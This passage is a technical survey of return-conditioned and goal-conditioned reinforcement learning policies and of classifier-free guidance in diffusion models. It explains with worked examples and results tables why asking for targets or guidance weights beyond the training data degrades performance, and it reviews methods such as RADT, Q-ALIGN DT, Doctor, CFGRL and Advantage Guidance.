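A high return in the data may owe more to luck than to good decisions. Suppose a player chooses once between a sure 5 points and a gamble that pays 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 point on average, so the sure choice is much better. If the recorded players took each option half the time, 5% of recordings ended with 10 points, and the player had gambled in all of them. By the formula for a return-conditioned policy, a policy asked for 10 gambles with probability

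0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

It earns 1 point on average. Had the user asked for 5, it would have earned 5 every time.

More data would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. The network has learned correctly that every score of 10 followed a gamble. The mistake is treating what people did when they got 10 as advice on how to get 10. Some researchers instead condition on an action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action does on average than the usual one.

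A lower target solves the problem in this game but not in every game. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which no target works. In a version with illustrative numbers, success scores 1 point and failure scores 0. A good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad action 10% of the time, but the recorded players chose the good action in only 10% of games and the bad action in the other 90%. Successes with the good action therefore make up 9% of all recordings, as do successes with the bad action, so a policy asked for 1 point takes each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of games, when always taking the good action would succeed in 90%. A policy asked for 0, the only other score in the data, takes the bad action about 99% of the time.

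Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved how large the damage from chance can be when the network learns perfectly from unlimited data. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let H be the number of steps. The theorem has three conditions:

- From every starting state, the recorded players reached the target with probability at least α.
- Each action has one normal result, and the chance of any other result is at most ε.
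- The target falls by exactly the reward earned at each step.

Then, on average,

target − achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. The limit is higher for scores that are rarer in the data, because a larger share of their occurrences may be flukes. If only 1% of recordings reached the target, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score.

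In a deterministic environment, ε and the shortfall are both zero, so a return-conditioned policy reaches any target that the recordings reached, even if few of them did. But for a target above every recorded return, α is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee even when the environment is deterministic.

### Rare scores without luck

A good return may be so rare that no real dataset would contain it, a practical problem that assuming unlimited data can hide. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic game in which this happens. The first move leads to one of two rooms. In the better room, each point takes one move, which the recorded players made 10% of the time. In the worse room, each point takes two moves, each of which they made 50% of the time, so their chance of scoring a point was 25%.

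Suppose the user asks for 3 points. Players earned 3 points with a probability of about 0.1% (0.1³) in the better room and 1.6% (0.25³) in the worse one, so the policy prefers the worse room. It chooses the better room only if the target is higher than the most points the worse room can give, which is about half the number of steps. In a game of 20 steps, the target would have to be more than ten points, and the chance that a recorded player earned that many is below one in ten billion. Temporal-difference learning avoids this problem because it needs examples of individual moves, not of whole successful games.

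They saw a milder version of this with neural networks. The task was to move a point around a plane, and the training data came from a random walk that drifted to the upper right. When the reward rose gradually towards a goal in the centre, RvS and Decision Transformer performed well, though not as well as the best value-based method. The researchers then changed the reward to +1 for each step inside the goal and -1 for each step in a ring around it. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare in the data. The return-conditioned policies did not learn to earn a positive return.

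### Joining a bad start to a good finish

A target can also be higher than any return recorded from the current starting point, even though recordings that started elsewhere reached it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this kind of stitching with the moving point and a wall that limited its routes to the goal.

In the first dataset, stitch-easy, some recordings went up from the start position and missed the goal, while others went from the left side to the goal. A policy could succeed by going up, as all recordings from the start position did, and switching to the second kind of route where the two crossed. The second dataset, stitch-hard, added recordings that went to the right from the start position, so following the most common behaviour no longer led to the crossing point.

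RvS did almost as well as the temporal-difference methods on stitch-easy. When it was given a target return that no recording from the start had achieved, it imitated the usual behaviour until it reached a place where the target was consistent with the data. It failed on stitch-hard, where the usual behaviour was to go right. So RvS succeeded on stitch-easy because its default behaviour happened to help, not because it had learned what the target required.

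Decision Transformer failed even on stitch-easy. It receives the recent history as well as the current state, and every recording with that history continued to the top of the map, so it did the same. These results reverse the ranking from the walking robot, where Decision Transformer handled high targets better than RvS because imitating typical behaviour keeps the robot upright. Here, the player has to reach a goal that typical behaviour misses.

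### Tests of whether policies hit their targets

Most of the work so far tested how high a policy could score. More recent studies measure alignment, here meaning only how close the achieved return comes to the requested one. Low targets matter as much as high ones in these studies. A game designer, for instance, may want one model to provide opponents of several strengths.

Tanaka and colleagues redesigned the transformer so that its actions had to depend on the target. Their version, RADT, processes returns separately from states and actions. One added layer attends only to returns, and another rescales each state or action token by amounts that depend on the return at that step. They tested seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of each dataset's returns, and scaled the errors so that this range equaled 100. Averaged over 12 robot datasets, the error was 19.5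 for Decision Transformer and 10.8 for RADT. In four Atari games it fell from 67 to 21, but most of that drop came from Qbert, where Decision Transformer's results varied greatly between training runs.

For the half-cheetah with medium data, RADT barely changed the error (36.3 against 36.9). A policy that ignored the target and always landed in the middle of the range would have had a lower error, 28.6. The medium recordings all come from one policy, so differences in their returns probably reveal little about which actions to take. If so, changing the architecture can't help much.

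All of these targets lay within the range of the data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) swept the target over D4RL's whole range of returns, including returns that some of the datasets do not reach. Its table of errors is useful to compare with the scores that the same methods achieve when asked for as high a return as possible.

| Method | Average alignment error | Best scores, summed over nine datasets |
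|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 685 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.9 | 740 |
| QT | 34.2 | 809 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 812 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 857 |

Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution. QT and QCS train the policy to prefer actions with a high estimated value. They score well, but they tend to pursue high returns whatever the target, so they miss low targets badly.

Chen and colleagues reported that Decision Transformer matched half-cheetah targets almost perfectly, whereas Yang and Zhang found that it barely responded to them. Part of the difference lies in the data and the targets. Chen and colleagues showed results for medium-replay data, which contain a wide variety of returns. On medium data, Decision Transformer's best score is about 43. If targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that scores 43 at every target has a root-mean-square error of about 30.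 Yang and Zhang measured 29.2, which is close to the error of a policy that ignores its target. But a policy that followed the target perfectly up to 43 and stayed there for higher targets would still have an error of about 25, because most of the error comes from targets that the policy cannot reach.

In one of these wider tests, on half-cheetah medium-replay data, RADT had an error of 50, compared with 31 for Decision Transformer. A policy that scored 10 at every target would have about the same error as RADT. RADT had tracked targets inside the same data very well, so it probably collapsed at higher ones, as DT-Concat did. On the hopper and walker versions of the test, it was more accurate than Decision Transformer. Making a network rely more on its target seems to improve control inside the trained range, but it can remove the protection that relying on the target less gave outside that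 range.

Q-ALIGN DT, Yang and Zhang's own method, trains the response to the target more directly. A second network estimates the value of each action. Training randomly shifts the target up or down, and the policy is penalized if the estimated value of its chosen action moves the opposite way. The penalty considers only the direction of the change because value estimates learned from recordings are often wrong in size. On medium half-cheetah data, the error fell to 12.4, with a best score of 65. A policy that tracked its target perfectly up to 65 and stayed at 65 for higher targets would have an error of about 12, so this policy follows its target almost up to its best score.

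Yang and Zhang also prove that, as the target goes to infinity, their policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so an extremely high request amounts to asking the policy to do its best. The proof assumes that the recordings cover the whole range of possible actions, which recordings of a real robot rarely do. If the value estimate for an unfamiliar action is too high, an extreme target will push the policy towards that action. This is one reason very high targets worry safety researchers.

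The learned link between target and behaviour can be useful outside its original task. Higher targets made the half-cheetah run faster, so Yang and Zhang used the target to control its speed in a related task that rewards running at a given speed. They converted each speed into a target return by linear interpolation, without training a new policy. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142 (closer to zero is better), while Decision Transformer scored −765. A method trained on the speed task, with example runs to guide it, scored −39.

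### Removing the best recordings

Researchers can test requests above the data maximum by removing the best recordings from the training data and asking for the returns those recordings reached, which are known to be feasible. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, using medium-replay data for the hopper (a one-legged robot) and the walker.

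Decision Transformer often missed targets in the thinned-out range. A model trained to fill gaps in recordings using the context on both sides was usually closer. Doctor, the paper's own system, was closest across a wide range of targets, including some near or above the best return left in the data.

Doctor samples several targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and estimates the return each action would lead to. It then takes the action whose estimate is nearest to the requested target. If the estimates are 70, 80 and 90, a target of 82 selects the action estimated at 80, and a target of 150 selects the one estimated at 90. When the target exceeds every estimate, Doctor picks the action with the highest estimate, so its performance should not collapse.

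Pei and colleagues prove that the error of the chosen action is at most

ρ + 2ε,

where ρ is the distance from the target to the nearest candidate's true value and ε is now the largest error in the value estimates. If the estimates are off by at most 5 points, Doctor's choice is at most 10 points further from the target than the best candidate. For a target of 150 in the example, ρ is 60, and that term keeps growing with the target. The theorem therefore limits the harm from a bad choice among the candidates, but it cannot make a better candidate appear. It also covers one decision at a time, so errors can still accumulate over an episode.

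With the best 10% of the hopper data removed, Doctor tracked targets better when it had more candidates. With only two, it behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned policy. On the walker's medium data, removing the value check raised the average error from 12.0 to 28.6. The check adds little time because the network processes all candidates together. But low targets remain difficult. In a maze demonstration, requests for 10, 40 and 80 points produced 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

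Another experiment used a simulated medical task in which a policy chooses treatments. Decision Transformer chose nearly the same treatments whether the target was 40% or 80% of the highest recorded return, even though both targets were well inside the data. Doctor's returns were 22% higher than plain cloning's at the lower target and 65% higher at the higher one, and it caused 52% and 40% fewer adverse events, respectively.

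### Generators asked for a target reward

The same request arises outside control, as when a user asks an image generator for a picture with a very high rating or a molecule generator for a compound that binds very strongly. Typically, a reward model learns from a small labelled set to predict ratings, then labels a larger collection of designs. A diffusion model trains on those designs with the predicted ratings as conditions, and at run time the user enters the desired rating.

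*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) divides the gap between the requested and the achieved reward into three parts: one from errors in the reward model, one from errors in how the diffusion model reproduces realistic designs with the requested rating, and one from unrealistic designs. The first two depend on how far the requested designs lie from the training data, so they grow as the target rises.

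As a made-up example of the first effect, suppose a design's true reward equals a feature x, but the reward model has learned 1.25 × x. A generator that follows its condition perfectly will answer a request for 2 with x = 1.6 and a request for 10 with x = 8. The relative error is the same, but the shortfall in true reward grows from 0.4 to 2, and the reward model still gives both designs exactly the requested scores.

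The second part grows because training examples become scarcer as the requested rating rises. If the predicted ratings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 2.3% of the training designs have a rating above 2, and about three in ten million have one above 5. The diffusion model's loss is an average over the training set, so errors at a requested rating of 5 add almost nothing to it.

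The generator may also produce unrealistic designs when asked for a much higher rating than those in its training data. A realistic picture or a stable molecule must satisfy many constraints unrelated to its rating, and the generator has learned those constraints only at familiar ratings. The reward model wasn't trained on such unrealistic designs, so its ratings can't be relied on to detect them.

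## Guidance: amplifying a condition beyond its trained effect

A user who wants a stronger effect does not have to enter a more extreme condition. With classifier-free guidance, the user can keep a familiar one, such as the prompt "a red car", and amplify the difference it makes. At every step of generation, the sampler mixes the network's scores for the unfinished output x with and without the condition, as described earlier:

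S(x, null) + w × [S(x, c) − S(x, null)].

Suppose an image generator is partway through removing noise, and it estimates one pixel's final brightness as 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With w = 3, guidance changes the estimate to 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8. With w = 8, the estimate is 1.3, which is brighter than white. Both of the network's estimates may be accurate, and the extrapolation comes only from multiplying their difference by w.

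The network's own estimates may then be wrong too, because each guided result is the input to the next step. A large weight produces half-finished images x unlike any in training, even though the condition stays within its trained range.

### The distribution that guidance aims for

For outputs without noise, the guidance formula is the score of a distribution proportional to

p(x | c)^w × p(x)^(1 − w).

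Researchers call this a tilted distribution. By Bayes' rule it is also proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^w, so it reweights the unconditional distribution towards outputs that are strong evidence of the condition.

The effect is easy to calculate with bell curves. Suppose the conditional distribution is N(1, 1) and the unconditional one is N(0, 1), where N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Their scores are 1 − x and −x, which differ by 1 everywhere. With w = 3, the guided score is −x + 3 × 1 = 3 − x, which is the score of N(3, 1). Guidance has moved the mean from 1 to 3 without changing the variance, and with w = 10 the mean would be 10. Only about 2% of the conditional model's outputs are above 3, but half of the guided outputs are when w = 3.

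A wider unconditional distribution gives a very different result. If it is N(0, 4), its score is −x/4, and the guided score at w = 3 is

−x/4 + 3 × [(1 − x) + x/4] = 3 − 2.5x = (1.2 − x) / 0.4.

This is the score of N(1.2, 0.4). The mean has hardly moved, but the variance has dropped by more than half. As w increases further, the mean approaches 4/3 but never exceeds it, and the variance shrinks towards zero. The ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional density is highest at x = 4/3, so a value there is the strongest evidence of the condition. Larger values are weaker evidence because the unconditional density is wider and falls more slowly beyond that point.

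An output can be strong evidence of a condition and still be unrealistic. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally wide groups centred on 1 and −1. A value of 1,000 belongs to the first group with near certainty, although neither group would ever produce it.

### Why real samplers miss it

A sampler applies the formula at every noise level, not only to finished outputs. At the noisy levels, the formula tilts two noisy distributions, which generally gives a different result from adding noise to the tilted distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to work from 2023. Later work found that samplers produce one distribution if they add fresh noise at each step and a different one if they don't, and that neither is the tilted distribution.

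In the bell-curve example, when the two variances are equal, the noisy scores differ by the same amount for every x, and a deterministic sampler produces exactly N(3, 1). With the wider unconditional distribution, the sampler no longer produces the target, N(1.2, 0.4). At the stage where signal and noise have equal weight, a noisy version of the target would have a variance of 0.70, but the formula gives the score of a distribution with a variance of 0.45, so the sampler pulls its samples together too early. With w = 3 and perfect scores, a starting noise value z ends at 1.5 + z/4, which gives a mean of 1.5 instead of 1.2 and a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.4.

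| Guidance weight | Tilted distribution: mean | Tilted distribution: variance | Deterministic sampler: mean | Deterministic sampler: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 1.29 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.00002 |

The sampler overshoots the intended mean and loses nearly all variety, even though the network in this example makes no errors. At w = 9, almost every starting point ends within 0.01 of 1.41.

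Pfrommer and colleagues solved a richer case exactly. In their model, one condition covers several groups of outputs, such as dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and the unconditional distribution is a single bell curve in the middle. Guidance multiplies each group's distance from the centre by w and shifts probability towards the output that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. They prove that this shift has a limit, so the outputs keep some variety at any weight. The proof assumes that the groups and the unconditional curve are equally wide, which they call unrealistic. In the table above, where the unconditional curve is wider, the variance keeps shrinking as the weight grows.

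### Images at high weights

Most image generators work on latents, compressed lists of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. Jin and colleagues found that latents in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 had larger norms (a measure of overall size) as the guidance weight rose, and that images from larger latents had more saturated colours. They also proved that guidance pushes samples outwards when the requested group lies at the outer edge of the data, as the group at 1 did in the first bell-curve example.

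As the guidance weight w increases, image quality first improves and then gets much worse. Jin and colleagues scored images with ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, using only ten sampling steps per image. The average score rose from 0.71 at w = 2 to 0.84 at w = 4, then fell to −0.14 at w = 10 and −0.66 at w = 15. Their method turns the latent towards the condition without making it much longer, and limits the turn to 60 degrees. With this method, the score was still 0.94 at w = 15. Removing the limit lowered the score at w = 8 from 0.97 to −0.78, so turning the latent without a limit also ruins images.

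*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) examines which part of the signal causes the extreme colours. Images were still oversaturated when fine detail was removed during generation, but less so when the broad colour signal was removed in areas where it barely changed from step to step. Song and Lai propose that small changes in the same direction add up over many steps, with guidance multiplying each by w, while changes that alternate in sign partly cancel. In Stable Diffusion XL, raising w from 5 to 15 increased average saturation from 0.31 to 0.39 and FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, from 91 to 113.

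Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) measured several of these effects together in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, again with ten steps per image.

| Guidance weight | Saturation | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 28.3 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 29.3 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 32.9 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 39.0 | 0.22 | 1.08 |

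Some of this damage comes from taking large steps. At w = 9, FID was 80 with five steps, 39 with ten and 29 with twenty. Saturation fell much less, from 0.59 to 0.48.

The diversity score barely changes, so these averages do not show the loss of variety that theory predicts. The score may count distorted images as varied ones. Jin, Shi and Gu's theory divides generation into three stages, and their other experiments test two of them more directly. In the first stage, when the image is mostly noise, guidance pulls every sample towards a magnified average of all the images that fit the prompt. In the middle stage, samples separate into groups, and fewer join the rarer groups because of the early pull. In the last stage, guidance draws the members of each group closer together.

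One experiment tested the early stage by comparing guidance weights that were high only at the start with weights that were high only later. For a prompt asking for a clean bathroom, a high early weight gave mostly similar rooms with large windows and cool colours, while a low early weight gave more varied layouts. Another experiment tested the last stage by making small changes to one half-finished image and then completing each version. The results differed about a quarter as much when the weight was high at the end as when it stayed low throughout. A schedule that peaks in the middle kept ImageReward at 0.93 and saturation at 0.30 for a nominal weight of 9. This schedule also applies less guidance in total, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

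Pfrommer and colleagues measured the loss of variety more clearly. They chose prompts for which an ordinary conditional model split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated images from the same 512 noise samples at each guidance weight. As the weight rose, more images matched the version that the sampler produced from noise with its broad structure removed. That output stands in for the zero-noise output in their theory. The other version became rarer but did not disappear.

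### Guidance as a way to improve a policy

Guidance can also make a policy better than the behaviour recorded in its training data when the condition is a label that marks an action as good. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proved that amplifying such a label cannot make the policy worse than the recorded behaviour if the labels and the sampling are exact.

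As before, β(a | s) is the recorded behaviour. Let Q be the average return if the player takes action a and then continues as in the recordings. The advantage A is Q minus the average of Q over the recorded actions in that state. Now consider a new policy proportional to

β(a | s) × f(A),

where f is never negative and never falls as A rises. The new policy's average Q in a state is the recorded average of f × Q, divided by the recorded average of f. Since f and Q rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages (Chebyshev's sum inequality). The new policy therefore does at least as well as the recorded one in every state, and a standard theorem extends this to the whole episode.

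Suppose the recorded players took two actions equally often, one worth 0 points and the other worth 10, and f is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The new policy takes the better action two-thirds of the time and averages 6.7 points instead of 5.

To bring in guidance, let the chance that an action carries the label "good" be proportional to f(A). By Bayes' rule, a policy conditioned on that label is proportional to β × f, and the difference between its score and the unconditional score is the gradient of log f. Multiplying the difference by w gives

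β(a | s) × f(A)^w.

In the example, setting w = 3 changes the factors from 1 and 2 to 1 and 8, so the policy takes the better action 8 times out of 9 and averages 8.9 points. For any w ≥ 0, f^w also never decreases as A increases, so the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee compares the new policy only with the recorded behaviour. It does not show that w = 3 is better than w = 2 over a whole episode, because Q is the value of taking one action and then returning to the recorded behaviour. The guarantee also requires samples from the tilted distribution, which diffusion samplers do not generally provide.

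### What CFGRL gained, and where the gains stopped

The simplest version of CFGRL, the method of Frans and colleagues, needs no estimates of Q. In this version, the condition is a goal, and f is the probability that the recorded behaviour would later reach it. Ordinary goal-conditioned cloning is the special case where the weight w is 1, so a user can take a cloned policy that was trained with a null token and raise w.

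Raising w from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on 17 of 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on three. The success rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a moving point, and from 13% to 37% in a task with one cube and camera images. It fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters.

A second version of CFGRL uses estimated advantages. Frans and colleagues tried guidance weights of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 on 17 tasks and kept the best weight for each. On most of these tasks, CFGRL matched or beat methods that fix the strength of the improvement during training. It succeeded 50% of the time on a robot-arm task called "square", compared with 16% for the best alternative they tested. But on a maze with teleporters for a four-legged robot, it succeeded only 19% of the time, compared with 38% for the best alternative. All the tests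 were in simulation.

When they varied the weight more finely in the goal tasks, success generally rose with it but sometimes fell past a certain point. They suggest that the policy had moved too far from its data. The point at which success starts to fall varies greatly between tasks. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, later tuned CFGRL with weights up to 15. The best weight was 2 or 3 on four groups of tasks with "play" data, in which the simulated robot had pursued random goals. On six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, it ranged from 5 to 15, and on three of these it was 15, the largest they tried.

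A probable reason is that nearly all actions in expert demonstrations are good, so conditioning on "good" changes the policy's output very little, and a small difference needs a large multiplier. If so, how far a guided policy has moved from its training data depends as much on the size of that difference as on w.

### A weight that should make no difference

The version of CFGRL with estimated advantages labels an action good if its advantage is zero or more, and bad otherwise. So f is either 1 or 0, and since 1^w = 1 and 0^w = 0, the ideal policy is the same for every positive w. It drops the below-average actions and keeps the others in their recorded proportions. Frans and colleagues point this out, but report that changing w still improved performance.

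Noise is the likely explanation. The sampler applies guidance while an action is unfinished and could still turn out good or bad. The probability that it will be good is therefore between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power changes it. Pfrommer and colleagues describe a proof that higher weights push samples towards the edge of the region that the condition allows, at least for some simple mixtures. Higher weights might similarly push a robot policy towards actions that are as far as possible from the bad ones. That could well be useful, but the improvement theorem doesn't cover it, because it concerns only the ideal policy.

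### Matching a number or maximising it

A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a slightly good action from an excellent one. Designers can instead condition on the advantage itself and ask for a high value. Zhou and Levine show that guidance on a numeric advantage has an unwanted effect.

Suppose each training label y is the action's advantage A plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. The tilted policy for a requested value y is then proportional to

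β(a | s) × exp(−w × (y − A)² / 2σ²).

The factor is largest when A equals y and falls as A moves away from y in either direction. Suppose the user asks for y = 2, with σ = 1 and w = 3. An action with an advantage of 2 gets a factor of 1, one with an advantage of 1 gets 0.22, and one with an advantage of 4 gets 0.0025. The policy therefore favours the mediocre action over the excellent one by a factor of about 90, and a higher weight increases this ratio.

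This behaviour suits a designer who wants game opponents of a chosen strength, but not one who wants the best possible play. As with target returns, asking for a larger number helps only up to the largest values in the training data.

### Policies that ignore the number

A simple advantage-conditioned policy often does not even produce actions with the requested advantage. Zhou and Levine trained one on 20 simulated manipulation tasks, following the 2019 design of Kumar and colleagues. Its actions had much the same advantages whatever value they requested, particularly on long tasks. The success rate was about the same whether they requested an advantage 0.5 or 3 standard deviations above average.

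They used two tests to find out why. The first compared the gradient of the training loss computed with the true advantage labels to the gradient computed with random ones. The cosine similarity between the two was close to 1, which means that they pointed in almost the same direction. Training was therefore adjusting the network in nearly the same way whether or not the labels were correct.

The second test compares how much the condition and the random starting noise each affect the action. Zhou and Levine kept the noise fixed and measured how much a flow policy's action changed when they moved the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They divided this by the change from drawing new noise at the median advantage, using squared distances for both. For the simple policy, the ratio was below one half, so new noise had more than twice the effect of changing the requested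 advantage.

A transformer with more than twice as many parameters did not solve the problem. The problem arises partly because a recording usually contains only one action for any exact state, so the network has few examples of how the action should change when only the requested advantage changes.

### Comparing a high request with a low one

Zhou and Levine's method, Advantage Guidance, changes both training and sampling. During training, one network learns the recorded behaviour without a condition, and a second learns only the correction needed to match the advantage label. For each recorded action, the method also samples seven more actions from the unconditional network, estimates their advantages and trains the second network on all eight, so that it sees several actions with different labels for the same state. After these changes, the sensitivity ratio rose above 1.

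At run time, the method replaces the usual guidance difference with one between a high request y₊ and a low request y₋:

S(a, null) + w × [S(a, y₊) − S(a, y₋)].

With bell-shaped label noise, the logarithm of the probability of a label contains −(y − A)² / 2σ². Subtracting this term for y₋ from the same term for y₊ cancels A² and leaves A × (y₊ − y₋) / σ² plus a constant. The tilted policy is then proportional to

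β(a | s) × exp(w × A × (y₊ − y₋) / σ²),

which always rises with A. An excellent action now gets a larger factor than a good one. The two requests can also be ordinary. Zhou and Levine used one standard deviation above the average advantage in each state and one below it, so neither was out of range.

The table gives average success rates, in per cent.

| Tasks | Training data | Simple advantage conditioning | CFGRL | Advantage Guidance |
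|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | Play | 91.8 | 84.9 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes | Play | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Scene | Play | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| 3×3 puzzle | Play | 2.9 | 1.5 | 79.3 |
| One block | Demonstrations | 73.5 | 77.9 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks | Demonstrations | 61.8 | 76.5 | 91.4 |
| Chamber | Demonstrations | 46.3 | 61.8 | 73.3 |

The new sampling formula, which contrasts two requests, accounts for only part of these gains. Zhou and Levine also sampled from the same trained networks with ordinary guidance, and with a single high request and no guidance. On the play data, both methods did about as well as the new formula, so the large gain on the puzzle came mostly from better training. On the demonstration data, the new formula was clearly better. A single high request failed badly there, probably because narrow, near-expert data contain few actions that are much better than the others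 in the same state.

Zhou and Levine report that performance still usually declines when w is too high, and the best values in their tests were between 1 and 4. The formula does not explain why the weight should matter at this scale. With their settings for the play data (σ = 0.1, and requests of 1 and −1), the exponent is 200 × w × A. Even at w = 1, if one action's advantage is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another's, its factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million, times larger. The ideal policy would therefore almost always take the best action that the data support, at any weight they tried. As with CFGRL, the theory gives the direction in which guidance moves the real policy but poorly predicts how far.

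A slower method avoids the extrapolation by sampling several actions from a plain cloned policy and taking the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, it did slightly better than Advantage Guidance on the play data but worse on the demonstrations.

### Guided robots that fall short

Guidance can fail at high weights even without a diffusion sampler. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) adds guidance to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method whose policies output an action directly. The condition is the robot's state, and the unconditional policy is a default action that ignores the state. A weight above 1 therefore exaggerates the robot's reaction to its state.

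For continuous movements, both policies are bell curves with the same spread, and the guided policy has the mean

default + w × (usual action − default).

This case matches the first bell-curve example, so the result is exactly the tilted distribution. If the default force on a joint is 0.1 and the usual force in some state is 0.5, a weight of 1.3 gives a force of 0.1 + 1.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.62.

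Qi and colleagues trained with a guidance weight of 1.1 and tested weights from 1 to 1.3 on six simulated tasks. Higher weights consistently helped a one-legged hopper and a robot balancing a pole. A humanoid and a two-legged walker did best at about 1.1 to 1.2. At 1.3, returns dropped sharply on the more complex tasks. An image generator's output would barely change at such a weight, but a robot's exaggerated movement changes its next state, and the robot then overreacts to that state too.

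The guidance weight could be set much higher in two simple tasks with a fixed list of actions. In one, the policy can only push a cart left or right to balance a pole. Returns rose as Qi and colleagues increased the weight from 1 to 20, especially for policies that had trained only briefly. If a policy would push right 70% of the time and the default is 50%, a weight of 20 makes it push right almost every time, but with the same force as before. In the continuous tasks, guidance instead creates movements that the policy would otherwise rarely or never make.

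The formula suggests that an over-guided robot would move too forcefully, at least where its usual action is already stronger than the default. Qi and colleagues measured returns, not forces or speeds, so their results show that the robots did worse at high weights but don't establish that forceful motion was the cause.

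## Goals outside the training set

Guidance can make a goal-conditioned policy pursue its goal more strongly, but training may never have paired that goal with the current state. Jung and colleagues separate two versions of this problem. In stitching, the training recordings contain both the current state and the goal, but no single recording leads from that state to the goal. In unseen-goal generalisation, the goal lies outside the range of goals in the recordings.

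### Why one ability does not bring the other

Suppose a warehouse robot is trained on recordings of drives from the dock to the lift and from the lift to the office. Driving from the dock to the office is a stitching problem. The recordings contain every turn the robot needs, and the hard part is choosing to drive to the lift first when the goal is the office. A spot two metres beyond the last recorded shelf is an unseen goal. The route is simple, but the network has to turn coordinates it has never received into the right motion.

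A robot can be good at stitching, which means combining parts of known routes into new ones, without being able to reach new goals, and the reverse is also true. For example, a robot that plans routes between places on a fixed list can stitch perfectly but can't plan a route to a place that isn't on the list. A robot that always drives straight towards its goal can reach a new place if nothing is in the way, but if it is sent from a dock to an office with a wall between them, it will hit the wall.

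Learned policies also show a split between stitching and reaching unseen goals. Goal-conditioned cloning failed the stitching tests of Ghugare and colleagues, but Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* that cloning from clean expert recordings could reach unseen goals on a plane. In the same task, a method that uses temporal-difference learning, the traditional tool for stitching, stayed in the region its recordings covered.

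Stitching tests also differ in what a policy must do. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call it exact stitching when two recordings share a waypoint, and generalised stitching when they don't. Shared waypoints are rare outside simple tasks. An ant crawling on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in an empty room almost never does. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also call a test open if the joined route is likely to pass through states that training never covered. A policy can fail an open test because it acts badly in those states, even if it has found the route.

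### Stitching recordings into longer routes

OGBench is a collection of simulated tasks for learning to reach goals from recordings. Its "stitch" datasets contain only short fragments, none of which reaches the test goals. *MSPR* (2026) reports several methods' average success rates on these datasets. With exact positions as input, goal-conditioned cloning and the temporal-difference method GCIQL each reached 32%. The best method without subgoals reached 61%, and HIQL, which first picks a nearby subgoal and then an action towards it, reached 87%. With camera images as input, the best method without subgoals fell to 49% and HIQL to 57%.

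Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, keep plain cloning and change the goals it trains on. Ordinary relabelling takes the goal from later in the same recording. Their method, TD-Aug, adds goals from a generative model M that predicts where the mixture of all the recorded behaviour could lead:

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(· | s, a) + γ × average of M(· | s′, a′).

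Here P gives the next state s′, and a′ is the action taken there. With probability 1 − γ, the model should produce s′. Otherwise it should produce a later state, as predicted from s′. With γ = 0.99, the generated state is 100 steps ahead on average. Because the model learns from its own predictions at s′, a prediction can start in one recording and continue in another. For the warehouse robot, the model could generate the office as a later result of driving from the dock to the lift. Training then includes the example "at the dock, aiming for the office, drive to the lift".

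The imagined goals raised average success from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% on tasks with images, and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks. These gains depended on training the generative model with temporal-difference learning. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) has the same aim, but adds an objective that shapes the policy's internal representations instead of generating data.

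### Longer distances to the goal

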